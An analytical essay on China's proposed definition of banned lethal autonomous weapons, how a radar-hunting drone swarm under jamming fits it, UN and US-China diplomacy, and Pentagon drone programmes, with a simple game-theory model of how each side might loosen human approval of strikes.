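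The swarm also lacks China's fourth feature, killing regardless of targets, because its software searches only for radars. That feature describes a weapon that does not discriminate between targets at all, so the swarm would still lack it even if a drone mistook a bus for a radar and hit it.

A swarm doesn't evolve in China's sense if its engineers finished training the software before launch, as the National University of Defence Technology apparently did for the test shown in January 2026. The manufacturer CETC lists learning fully by themselves during operations among the things that Chinese swarms cannot yet do. This implies that Chinese engineers could not build the banned weapon today.

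The swarm therefore has one of the five features, although its software chose every radar it attacked.

### The same swarm after the link fails

If an enemy jams the swarm's radio link ten minutes after launch and the drones keep attacking radars, the swarm may or may not now meet the "no way to terminate" condition, depending on what that phrase describes.

The phrase could refer to how the weapon was designed. In that case the drones would not meet the condition, because they would obey a recall order if one got through. Governments have good reason to prefer this reading, since otherwise an enemy could turn a lawful weapon into a banned one by jamming its communications.

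The phrase could also describe the attack as it happens. On that reading, the swarm does meet the condition, because nobody can stop the drones until the jamming ends. This reading is also reasonable, because engineers know that enemies will jam their drones. If they program the drones to keep attacking when jammed, they have built a weapon that nobody can stop in the conditions they expect it to face.

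Running out of battery should not count as termination. The drones of CETC's Swarm-2 launcher can fly for little more than an hour, so an attack by them would soon end by itself, but if that counted, no drone could ever meet the condition of being impossible to terminate. There is a stronger case for counting a time limit set by a person. If the drones lock their weapons after ten minutes without contact, people have ended the attack, though they had to choose the moment in advance.

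Radio silence is an easier case than jamming. The captain of a silent warship can still recall the drones but chooses not to, so the operation can be terminated at any time.

In its paper, China asks for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, but not for termination, the feature that matters most for drones an enemy will try to jam.

| Feature | Link working | Link jammed, drones still attacking |
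|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Present | Present |
| No human intervention or control throughout | Absent | Arguable: depends on whether the task includes the launch |
| No way to terminate | Absent | Arguable: depends on whether the phrase describes the design or the situation |
| Killing regardless of conditions and targets | Absent | Absent |
| Learning beyond human expectations | Absent | Absent |
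| Would China's proposal ban it? | No | No |

Even if both arguable features were judged to apply, the swarm would have only three of the five. The ban would therefore not cover a swarm that hunts for targets no one has looked at and that cannot be stopped.

### Neither acceptable nor unacceptable

The 2022 paper has a second category, "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which countries would regulate rather than ban. These may be highly autonomous but must be "always under human control", and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". They must also follow the basic rules of the law of war, such as the requirement to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

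The jammed swarm fails this test because nobody can suspend it. It therefore fits neither of the paper's two categories, acceptable and unacceptable. Many of the weapons that armies want for use under heavy jamming would also fit neither.

The standard for acceptable weapons is much stricter than the ban, and outsiders can judge Chinese industry's weapons by it. CETC's engineers say that their drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal". If the mission is an attack and the missing signal is the operator's, the drones do not meet China's description of an acceptable weapon. However, China may not have meant "at any time" literally, because that would rule out a drone that its operator cannot stop in the last second of its dive, and no government is likely to accept that.

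The paper is weaker on enforcement than on the standard, because it leaves countries to choose their measures "based on their own national situation". China could therefore decide for itself whether Atlas complies, without having to show anyone how the software works.

Seven European countries, including France and Germany, also proposed two categories in 2022. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the countries would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. That criterion is far broader than China's five features, though a government could still argue that the officer who launched a jammed swarm was its commander.

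Campaigners want an even broader definition. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input. The radar-hunting swarm would count even if its link worked and the officer could recall the drones, because their sensors picked out the radars.

### Votes and summits

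Vote totals in the UN General Assembly show wide support for new rules on autonomous weapons, but they don't show how China voted. In December 2025, the Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed another resolution with 163 countries in favour.

A separate 2025 resolution, on AI in the military domain, arranged for three days of talks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists the countries that voted against it as the United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, so China either supported it, abstained or did not vote. Supporting the talks would have committed China to little.

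At the international summits on responsible military AI, China has been more willing to endorse general language than detailed commitments. It endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed blueprint from Seoul in 2024. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration from the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026.

China's papers from late 2025 are also too general to show an engineer what a drone should do when it loses radio contact. In a working paper for the weapons convention, China (2025) said that military AI should help to maintain peace, comply with humanitarian law and keep collateral casualties to a minimum. The arms control white paper that Beijing published that November treats military AI as needing international governance.

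In September 2026, the convention's 128 members finally agreed at the Geneva talks on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). China is a member, so it must at least have chosen not to block it.

A review conference in November then gave government experts two years to draw up an international instrument. Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that the experts may recommend a binding treaty but have no mandate to negotiate one. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the agreement.

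Whatever China's real preference is, it benefits from supporting a treaty on autonomous weapons as long as other countries block one, because it does not have to accept the restrictions a treaty would impose.

### What Xi agreed with two American presidents

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This is more specific than anything China has said about drones, because it identifies a decision that people must make. But it applies only to nuclear weapons. A conventional swarm hunting missile launchers might destroy one carrying a nuclear warhead and start a nuclear crisis, even though no machine had decided to use nuclear weapons.

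Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. In September they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China expected the next round of talks in November. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

The dialogue has mostly concerned dangers other than swarms. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computer systems in either country. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. A drone swarm attacking the targets its commander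 intended is not an incident of this kind.

On the eve of the November meetings, Bessent slightly broadened the agenda. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent described an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him putting it in three ways, which differ a good deal:

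- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would rule out every real swarm, including American ones, because software divides the tasks.

- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This might cover an attack on an aircraft carrier but not one on a single radar, depending on who decides what is major.

- Nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". An operator who presses the launch button on an Atlas command vehicle would satisfy this, even if software did everything else.

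China's account is less detailed. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

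Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but until Beijing confirms it, Bessent's account is better evidence of the outcome Washington wants than of a Chinese commitment. No results from a separate round of expert talks appear to have become public by early December.

### Cover for development or a workable minimum

Critics suspect that China chose its definition to get credit for supporting a ban while protecting its own programmes. CNAS pointed out that on the day China called for a ban in 2018, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms. This was probably the contest whose rules barred human intervention from take-off to landing. A ban on use alone would not have covered the contest. It would not have covered any armed swarm that resulted either, unless the swarm also killed indiscriminately and taught itself unexpected skills.

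China's ban would also add little to the law of war, which already forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target. The ban would apply only to weapons that kill indiscriminately, and the law already bars armies from using most of these.

China defends a narrow definition by arguing that a broad one would produce no treaty. The 2022 paper argues that the technology has both civilian and military uses, and that broader discussions bring out more disagreement. This is true in a forum that works by consensus, and the weak result of November 2026 supports it. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes a journal article that calls the 2018 definition "somewhat narrow" but says that China continued to endorse a legally binding instrument.

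The paper's model is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which belongs to the same convention. That protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development, or lasers made for other purposes. A ban on use alone therefore looks less suspicious than critics suggest, because governments took this approach the last time they agreed in this forum to ban a new weapon before it had spread.

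But governments that joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers gave something up, because those lasers were real weapons that armies could have bought. Nobody has shown a weapon with China's five features, and it is hard to think of a commander who would want one. A weapon that attacks regardless of target and that its owner cannot stop is about as dangerous to the owner's troops as to the enemy's.

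A narrow ban could still have been a useful first step if China had paired it with firm rules for everything else, such as a requirement that all countries make their drones lock their weapons within a set time of losing contact with the operator. Instead, it left each government to set its own rules for acceptable weapons. This is the strongest reason to think that China wants to keep its freedom of action. The proposal could still be sincere, because a government can fear runaway weapons and also want to keep its swarms, and China's definition allows both.

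### How much diplomatic text reveals about military practice

China's proposed ban would permit a swarm to choose and attack radars without further approval, but this is weak evidence that the PLA plans to use swarms that way. Writers in PLA Daily want a human commander to keep final authority, which is already more human control than the ban would require. The five features set the limit of what China wants to remain legal, and the PLA's own rules could be much tighter.

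The phrase "always under human control" is not reliable evidence of how Chinese weapons work. A diplomat can write it without knowing how CETC's software behaves, and it could describe either an operator who approves each target or one who can only call off the attack.

China's statements on autonomous weapons are stronger evidence of its intentions when they involve a real concession, such as giving up a weapon it has already tested or letting foreign inspectors watch a swarm lose its communications link. Repeating that humans should control AI requires no concession. The 2024 statement by Xi and Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons falls in between. It is specific, but it probably required neither leader to give up anything, since leaders have little wish to hand that decision to a machine.

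Even a promise that required sacrifice would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but a single software setting may determine whether a swarm waits for human approval before attacking. An army could leave the setting on for a demonstration and turn it off in a war without changing how the drones look.

Negotiations over the next two years could reveal more about China's position than the papers do, because experts will have to agree on wording that distinguishes one weapon from another. If China accepted a ban on weapons with only two or three of the features in its definition, it would be hard to argue that the definition was meant only to avoid limits on its own weapons. Its response to a rule on what weapons may do after losing contact with their operators would reveal even more, because such a rule would limit weapons that Chinese companies say they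 can already build.

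## How Chinese demonstrations and American programmes push on each other

Trump and Xi may have agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military decisions, but neither government can inspect the software in the other's drones. Each has to guess how much the other lets its drones decide, and that guess can affect its own rules. In reciprocal pressure, each side loosens its own limits because it believes the other has done so or will.

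Competition to give software more authority differs from ordinary competition in weapons, though the two are easy to confuse. An army can double its stock of drones to match a rival without giving its software any new authority. There is good evidence that China's strength pushes the United States to buy more drones, but much less evidence that either country has relaxed human approval of strikes because of the other.

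### What Chinese authors learned from American swarms

Many early Chinese papers on swarms came from specialists who followed the American military. 陳 and 徐 trace the idea of swarms to an American concept of the late 1990s. PLA theorists also borrowed their model of decision-making from John Boyd.

These origins make the texts hard to interpret. An officer who describes an American swarm in detail may want the PLA to copy it or defend against it, or may just have the job of reporting on it. Xu and Feng's article on Ukraine's Delta system is ambiguous in the same way.

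The record flights were more openly competitive, but the two countries were competing over how many drones they could fly at once. Chinese state media covered CETC's 2017 flight of 119 drones as a contest of numbers and left out Perdix, the American test that had delegated more to software.

Some Chinese authors write about the United States delegating military decisions to machines. In 2024, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology warned that autonomous weapons would make "an individual hegemonic country" more willing to use force. A Chinese official could use that argument to support a ban on such weapons, or to demand that the PLA build them too.

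### From Replicator to an Autonomous Warfare Command

American officials explain their programmes in public, so China's influence on those programmes is easier to trace. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She presented it as a way to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion article in Defense One, also calls Replicator a strategic counter to China.

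Replicator fell short of its goals. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays. Some drones were unfinished or existed only as concepts when the Pentagon chose them. In field exercises, the software often failed to identify targets or to coordinate groups of vehicles. A Chinese planner who took Replicator's announcement as a sign that American swarms would soon choose their own targets would have badly overestimated them.

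The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and gave its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. Newsmax links the new urgency to officials' warnings that China could try to seize Taiwan as early as 2027.

DAWG received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026), more than 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) suggests this would be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The real growth in drone work is probably much smaller. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all the department's unmanned efforts, from procurement to training, so part of the increase comes from moving existing work into one budget. By mid-October, Congress had not approved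 the money.

The organization has already changed again. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for drone warfare on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, DefenseScoop). Two weeks later, an official said that a new task force within Special Operations Command was absorbing DAWG (UA.News, *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*).

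A team called Project Agincourt is planning the Autonomous Warfare Command. In a memo of 30 November, the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The president can create the command himself, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, but the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may require a new law. A Senate committee has proposed its own version, a robotics command with more limited buying powers.

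West and Strasiser describe the command's mission as building cost-effective unmanned forces at scale while "winning the cost exchange". PLA Daily had printed a very similar argument for cheap drones in March. Both arguments are about price and production, not who approves a strike.

### When more drones mean less checking

Two American competitions are more relevant to control. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, included one of them, Swarm Forge, in its January 2026 AI strategy. Swarm Forge is for finding, testing and scaling up new ways of fighting with and against AI.

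The other is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one person command a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement on it and dates the competition's launch to January. CCTV showed one soldier with 200 drones the same month. Neither is likely to have caused the other, since a competition and a flight test both take months to prepare. More likely, both militaries want to fly more drones than they have operators for.

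Buying more drones can weaken human approval of targets without anyone deciding to weaken it or changing the written rule. If an army buys ten times as many drones, each with its own target, and trains no more operators, each operator has ten times as many targets to check. Operators will have to rush the checks, or their commanders will start approving types of target in advance.

China can push the United States towards delegating targeting decisions to machines just by having more ships and missiles to shoot at, whether or not Chinese drones choose their own targets. An army can avoid this by training more operators.

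### What Directive 3000.09 allows

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 2012. Its latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January. Hicks approved it seven months before she announced Replicator, so she evidently saw no contradiction between matching China's numbers and keeping rules on human judgement.

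Under the directive, a weapon's commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. In a letter to Hegseth, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote that the directive also requires autonomous weapons to operate within a limited area, allow people to terminate their use and resist enemy manipulation.

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. When the Pentagon revised it in 2023, defence official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Even an American colonel working on drone defences said in 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorize the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". The same confusion appears in a later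 statement, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

A suspicious Chinese analyst could compare such statements with the directive and conclude that American officials are lying, though some may not know their own policy. American analysts face a similar problem with China, whose proposed ban would permit a swarm that hunts for radars within an area an officer has chosen. The American directive could also permit such a swarm if it passed the required reviews. Officials in both countries can therefore say that humans remain in control, while critics can point to rules that would let software pick the targets.

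The American rules may be about to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December. Trump's instructions could support looser or tighter rules, because he asked for both the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and AI that people can steer and control.

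Gallego worried that a rushed revision would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also said an enemy might deliberately trigger such an incident to get American forces expelled from an allied country. Congress may yet impose its own limits. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

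Trump also ordered an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy previously had no fixed revision schedule. At each review, officials who want looser rules will be able to point to whatever China has broadcast since the last one, while those who want tighter rules will be able to cite that year's accidents.

### Who cites China, and for what

American officials readily name China when they ask for more drones. Few statements cite a rival's behaviour to justify less human approval, and those that come closest do not name a country.

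The clearest example of rivals' progress influencing American plans is the targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried its report. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

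This official American text links rivals' AI to less human control. But it also gives speed as a reason, its "adversaries" could include Russia or Iran, and "may require" is a forecast rather than an order. The text also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

In his June memorandum, Trump complained that competitors were using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He offered no evidence, and if he meant the PLA, its published writings mostly contradict him. Still, the same memorandum contains the order to update the directive, so the complaint could easily be used to justify looser rules.

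Hegseth was blunter about speed in a memo to commanders, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*: "Military AI is going to be a race." He thought the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". He was writing about military AI in general, so the imperfection he would accept could be anything from a clumsy logistics program to a drone that sometimes attacks the wrong vehicle.

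| Official statement | Rival it mentions | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hicks's announcement of Replicator, August 2023 | China, by name | More drones |
| Hegseth's AI memo, January 2026 | None in the quoted passages | Faster use of AI, with more tolerance of flaws |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | "Adversaries" | Possible future use of fully autonomous systems |
| Trump's memorandum, June 2026 | "Competitors" | Faster use of AI and an updated directive |
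| Project Agincourt memo, November 2026 | None in the quoted passages | Cheap drones at scale |

The Congressional Research Service has reported an older view that the United States might have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This is a clear example of reciprocal pressure, but it describes what officials might do later.

Human control can also weaken without any official argument for weakening it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials about ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles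 had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February. This understaffing happened without reference to China, and such shortages could weaken human control more than a Chinese broadcast could.

### From a broadcast to a looser rule

If a demonstration did lead a rival to relax human approval, the process would probably have four steps:

1. A broadcast shows how many drones flew and what they hit, but not who approved the strike.

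2. Foreign planners assume that nobody did, because that is the most dangerous possibility.

3. Officials use this assumption to justify giving their own drones more authority.

4. The country that made the broadcast cites the new foreign programme as a reason to loosen its own rules.

The broadcast of CETC's Atlas system in March 2026 fits the first step, and some of the press took the second within days or weeks. Planners have a better reason than the press to assume the worst. A warship's crew facing 96 drones has to stop them, whoever chose the targets. Who chose them matters only if the crew intends to jam the operator's link. Jamming would stop attacks by drones that still need approval but not by those that already have it, so a captain who relied on it and guessed wrong could lose the ship.

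This is a good argument for buying interceptors as well as jammers, but not for letting the captain's own drones attack without approval. The third step holds only if approval takes so long that an army requiring it will lose to one that doesn't. That is plainly false for a radar that stays in place all day, though more plausible for fifty moving vehicles.

Confusion over what "on the loop" means could push the two countries in different directions. American readers of Li Jiafu could overestimate how much China delegates to machines. Chinese officers who used Li's definitions could underestimate how much the United States delegates, and might feel less pressure to do the same.

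The last step, in which Chinese officials argue that the PLA should relax human approval because the United States has done so, is the hardest to document. Clear statements to that effect are hard to find, although officials have plenty of American material to cite, including the April doctrine. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats also got a UN draft's requirement that a human verify AI-selected targets removed, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. The PLA Daily articles that call for faster decisions base their case mainly on recent wars and the nature of dispersed operations.

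### A two-player example

A simple game shows when a broadcast could change a country's choice. Two countries each decide whether to keep human approval for strikes or let software approve them. The table gives invented payoffs for the country that is choosing, where higher is better.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 4 | 0 |
| Delegate | 3 | 2 |

Both countries are best off if neither delegates decisions to machines, because they avoid accidents and neither falls behind. The worst outcome for either country is to keep requiring human approval while its rival delegates and acts faster.

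Let p be the chance that the rival keeps approval. The average payoffs are:

keep approval: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

delegate: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Keeping approval is better than delegating when 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is greater than two-thirds. At p = 0.8, keeping approval is worth 3.2 and delegating 2.8. If a broadcast lowers p to 0.6, keeping approval is worth 2.4 and delegating 2.6, so the country delegates, even though the rival may have changed only what it shows on television.

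If the rival finds out, it will delegate too, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0. Both countries then get 2 when they could have had 4. Even if the first country was wrong to fear that its rival would delegate, acting on that fear causes the rival to do so.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the amount by which a broadcast should lower p. A planner who puts p at 0.8 thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the rival keeps approval. At 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Lowering p from 0.8 to 0.6 is justified only if a delegating rival was 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7, times as likely to make that broadcast as a rival that keeps approval. Even lowering p to the two-thirds threshold requires a ratio of 2.

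The Atlas broadcast is compatible both with an operator who approved the strike and with software that acted alone, and CCTV had much the same reasons to air it in either case, so the ratio should be near 1 and p should barely change. A planner who always assumes the worst skips this calculation, sets p to zero and delegates regardless of what the broadcast shows.

Other payoffs give quite different results:

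| What changes | Keep approval | Delegate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4p | 2 + p | Depends on p |
| Delegating alone pays 5, not 3 | 4p | 2 + 3p | Always delegate |
| Keeping approval alone pays 3, not 0 | 3 + p | 2 + p | Always keep approval |

If delegating alone is worth 5, the country delegates even when it is certain that its rival won't. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Broadcasts and reassurance make no difference, because no belief about the rival could change the country's choice. Only a limit that the countries could enforce would help.

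The only country to keep approval might get a payoff of 3 if its rival's software were poor, because the rival's drones would waste warheads on decoys and sometimes hit their own side. The country would then have no reason to copy its rival. The RAND team's doubts about AI making tactical decisions, and the failures in Replicator's field exercises, suggest that this case deserved more attention than it got in 2026.

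The right payoffs probably depend on the target. Requiring human approval for a strike on a runway has almost no disadvantage, so an army should keep it whatever its rival does. Delegating the decision to a machine may always be better against missiles seconds from a ship. A broadcast matters most for targets in between, such as columns of moving vehicles, where approval slows the strike but not overwhelmingly.

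Promises do little in the original game, because a country benefits when its rival keeps human approval, whatever it plans to do itself. It gets 4 instead of 0 if it keeps approval too, and 3 instead of 2 if it delegates. Either kind of country would promise to keep humans in charge, so its rival can't tell from the promise which kind it is. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games of this type in 1990, and it applies to what Bessent says Xi and Trump agreed. A demonstration in which foreign observers cut the operator's link and watch the drones lock their weapons would be more informative, though an army could still change the software afterwards.

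The game leaves out an important option, which is to build drones that can attack without approval but set them to wait for it. If changing the setting takes an hour, a country does not have to delegate in peacetime to avoid being caught unprepared, so keeping approval is safer. The drawback is that its rival can see the capability but not the setting.

### Jamming, industry and deterrence

The United States would want drones that can work without a communications link even if China had never broadcast a swarm. In June 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit tested in Alaska whether long-range attack drones could find and hit targets with their navigation and communications disrupted. Military Times' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reports that four companies had contracts for the project, including two Ukrainian firms whose drones were already flying in the war. The trial took place seven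 months before CCTV showed the 200-drone test. China had shown other swarms by the time of the trial, so the dates do not rule out Chinese influence, but the involvement of Ukrainian firms suggests that the demand came from the war in Ukraine.

American officials often cite Ukraine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the drone war there had caught the United States "flat-footed", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones. Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million this year. An official explaining the 2027 budget request to DefenseScoop also pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and at scale.

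China still matters to this explanation because of its jammers. Newsmax reports that a Pentagon analysis found many of Replicator's systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and communications, as would be likely in a Pacific war. A drone that cannot reach its operator has to act on earlier orders or abandon its mission. This would be true even if every Chinese drone waited for a human's approval. The PLA has the same reason to worry about American jamming. Both countries could therefore delegate more decisions to drones because of each other's jamming, without either believing that the other had delegated any. The outcome would look like reciprocal pressure, but assurances about human approval would not stop it.

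Companies also gain when governments fear a rival's swarms. Hindustan Times reports that Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone company Anduril, belong to a group that studies future warfare for the Pentagon. CETC sells swarms to the PLA and makes some of the boldest claims about them. Commercial interest helps explain why there is so much talk of autonomy in both countries and why budgets grow. It explains less about strike approval, because a company can sell the same drone with or without an approval screen. Companies have an incentive to advertise the most autonomous version and let the buyer choose.

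Displays meant to deter make a rival's guesses even worse. China may want American planners to believe that its swarms would keep attacking under jamming, because that makes them more frightening. Vague phrases such as "zero signal" encourage that belief. But in the game above, frightening a rival lowers its estimate of p and makes it more likely to delegate, which hurts both countries. China could avoid some of this by advertising the number of drones while showing an operator approve the strike, since two hundred drones would still be a serious threat.

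Domestic politics also matters. Trump's memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and Hegseth complains about committees that take months or years. Both men might well have wanted fewer reviews even without a foreign rival to point to.

Of these explanations, jamming best accounts for the demand for drones that can act without an operator, because engineers were testing for that problem. Chinese numbers best account for the scale of American buying. The belief that Chinese drones already attack without approval appears least in official documents, although it may appear more in classified assessments.

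### The case against the arms-race framing

Critics of the phrase "AI arms race" say that the comparison is doubtful and is used to justify haste. In 2021 Scharre, who set out the four models of swarm control, argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense, but that competition could still lead armies to cut corners on safety.

The spending part of his argument is weaker now. DAWG's requested $54.6 billion would be about 3.6 per cent of the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion request, a large share for a single office. But the $54.6 billion covers all kinds of unmanned work, much of it unrelated to targeting decisions, and it doesn't show whether China is spending in response.

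Calling this a race also implies that whoever finishes first wins. That makes some sense for production, because an army with more drones can overwhelm a defence. It makes much less sense for removing human approval, because an army that lets its software strike before the software can reliably recognize targets adds a new risk of hitting its own troops.

Not all officials who believe in the race draw Hegseth's conclusion. Michael says the United States leads China in AI by six months to a year, yet he insists on "appropriate human judgment at every level". If he is right about the lead, the United States can use some of that time for testing. Hegseth could answer that a year is short when an army takes several years to introduce a weapon, but that is a reason to buy weapons faster and has little to do with who approves a strike.

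The race framing can also make cooperation look naive. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, discusses steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such work is pointless if delegating is always the better choice. If the choice depends on what each country believes about the other, as in the original game, even modest evidence of restraint could matter a great deal. Officials who keep describing a race make that evidence harder to believe.

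The critics are right that a race is a poor description of the pressure on human approval, but even without a race, either country could overreact to the other. American planners could read too much into one broadcast demonstration and loosen a rule they would otherwise have kept, and Chinese planners could do the same with the April doctrine.
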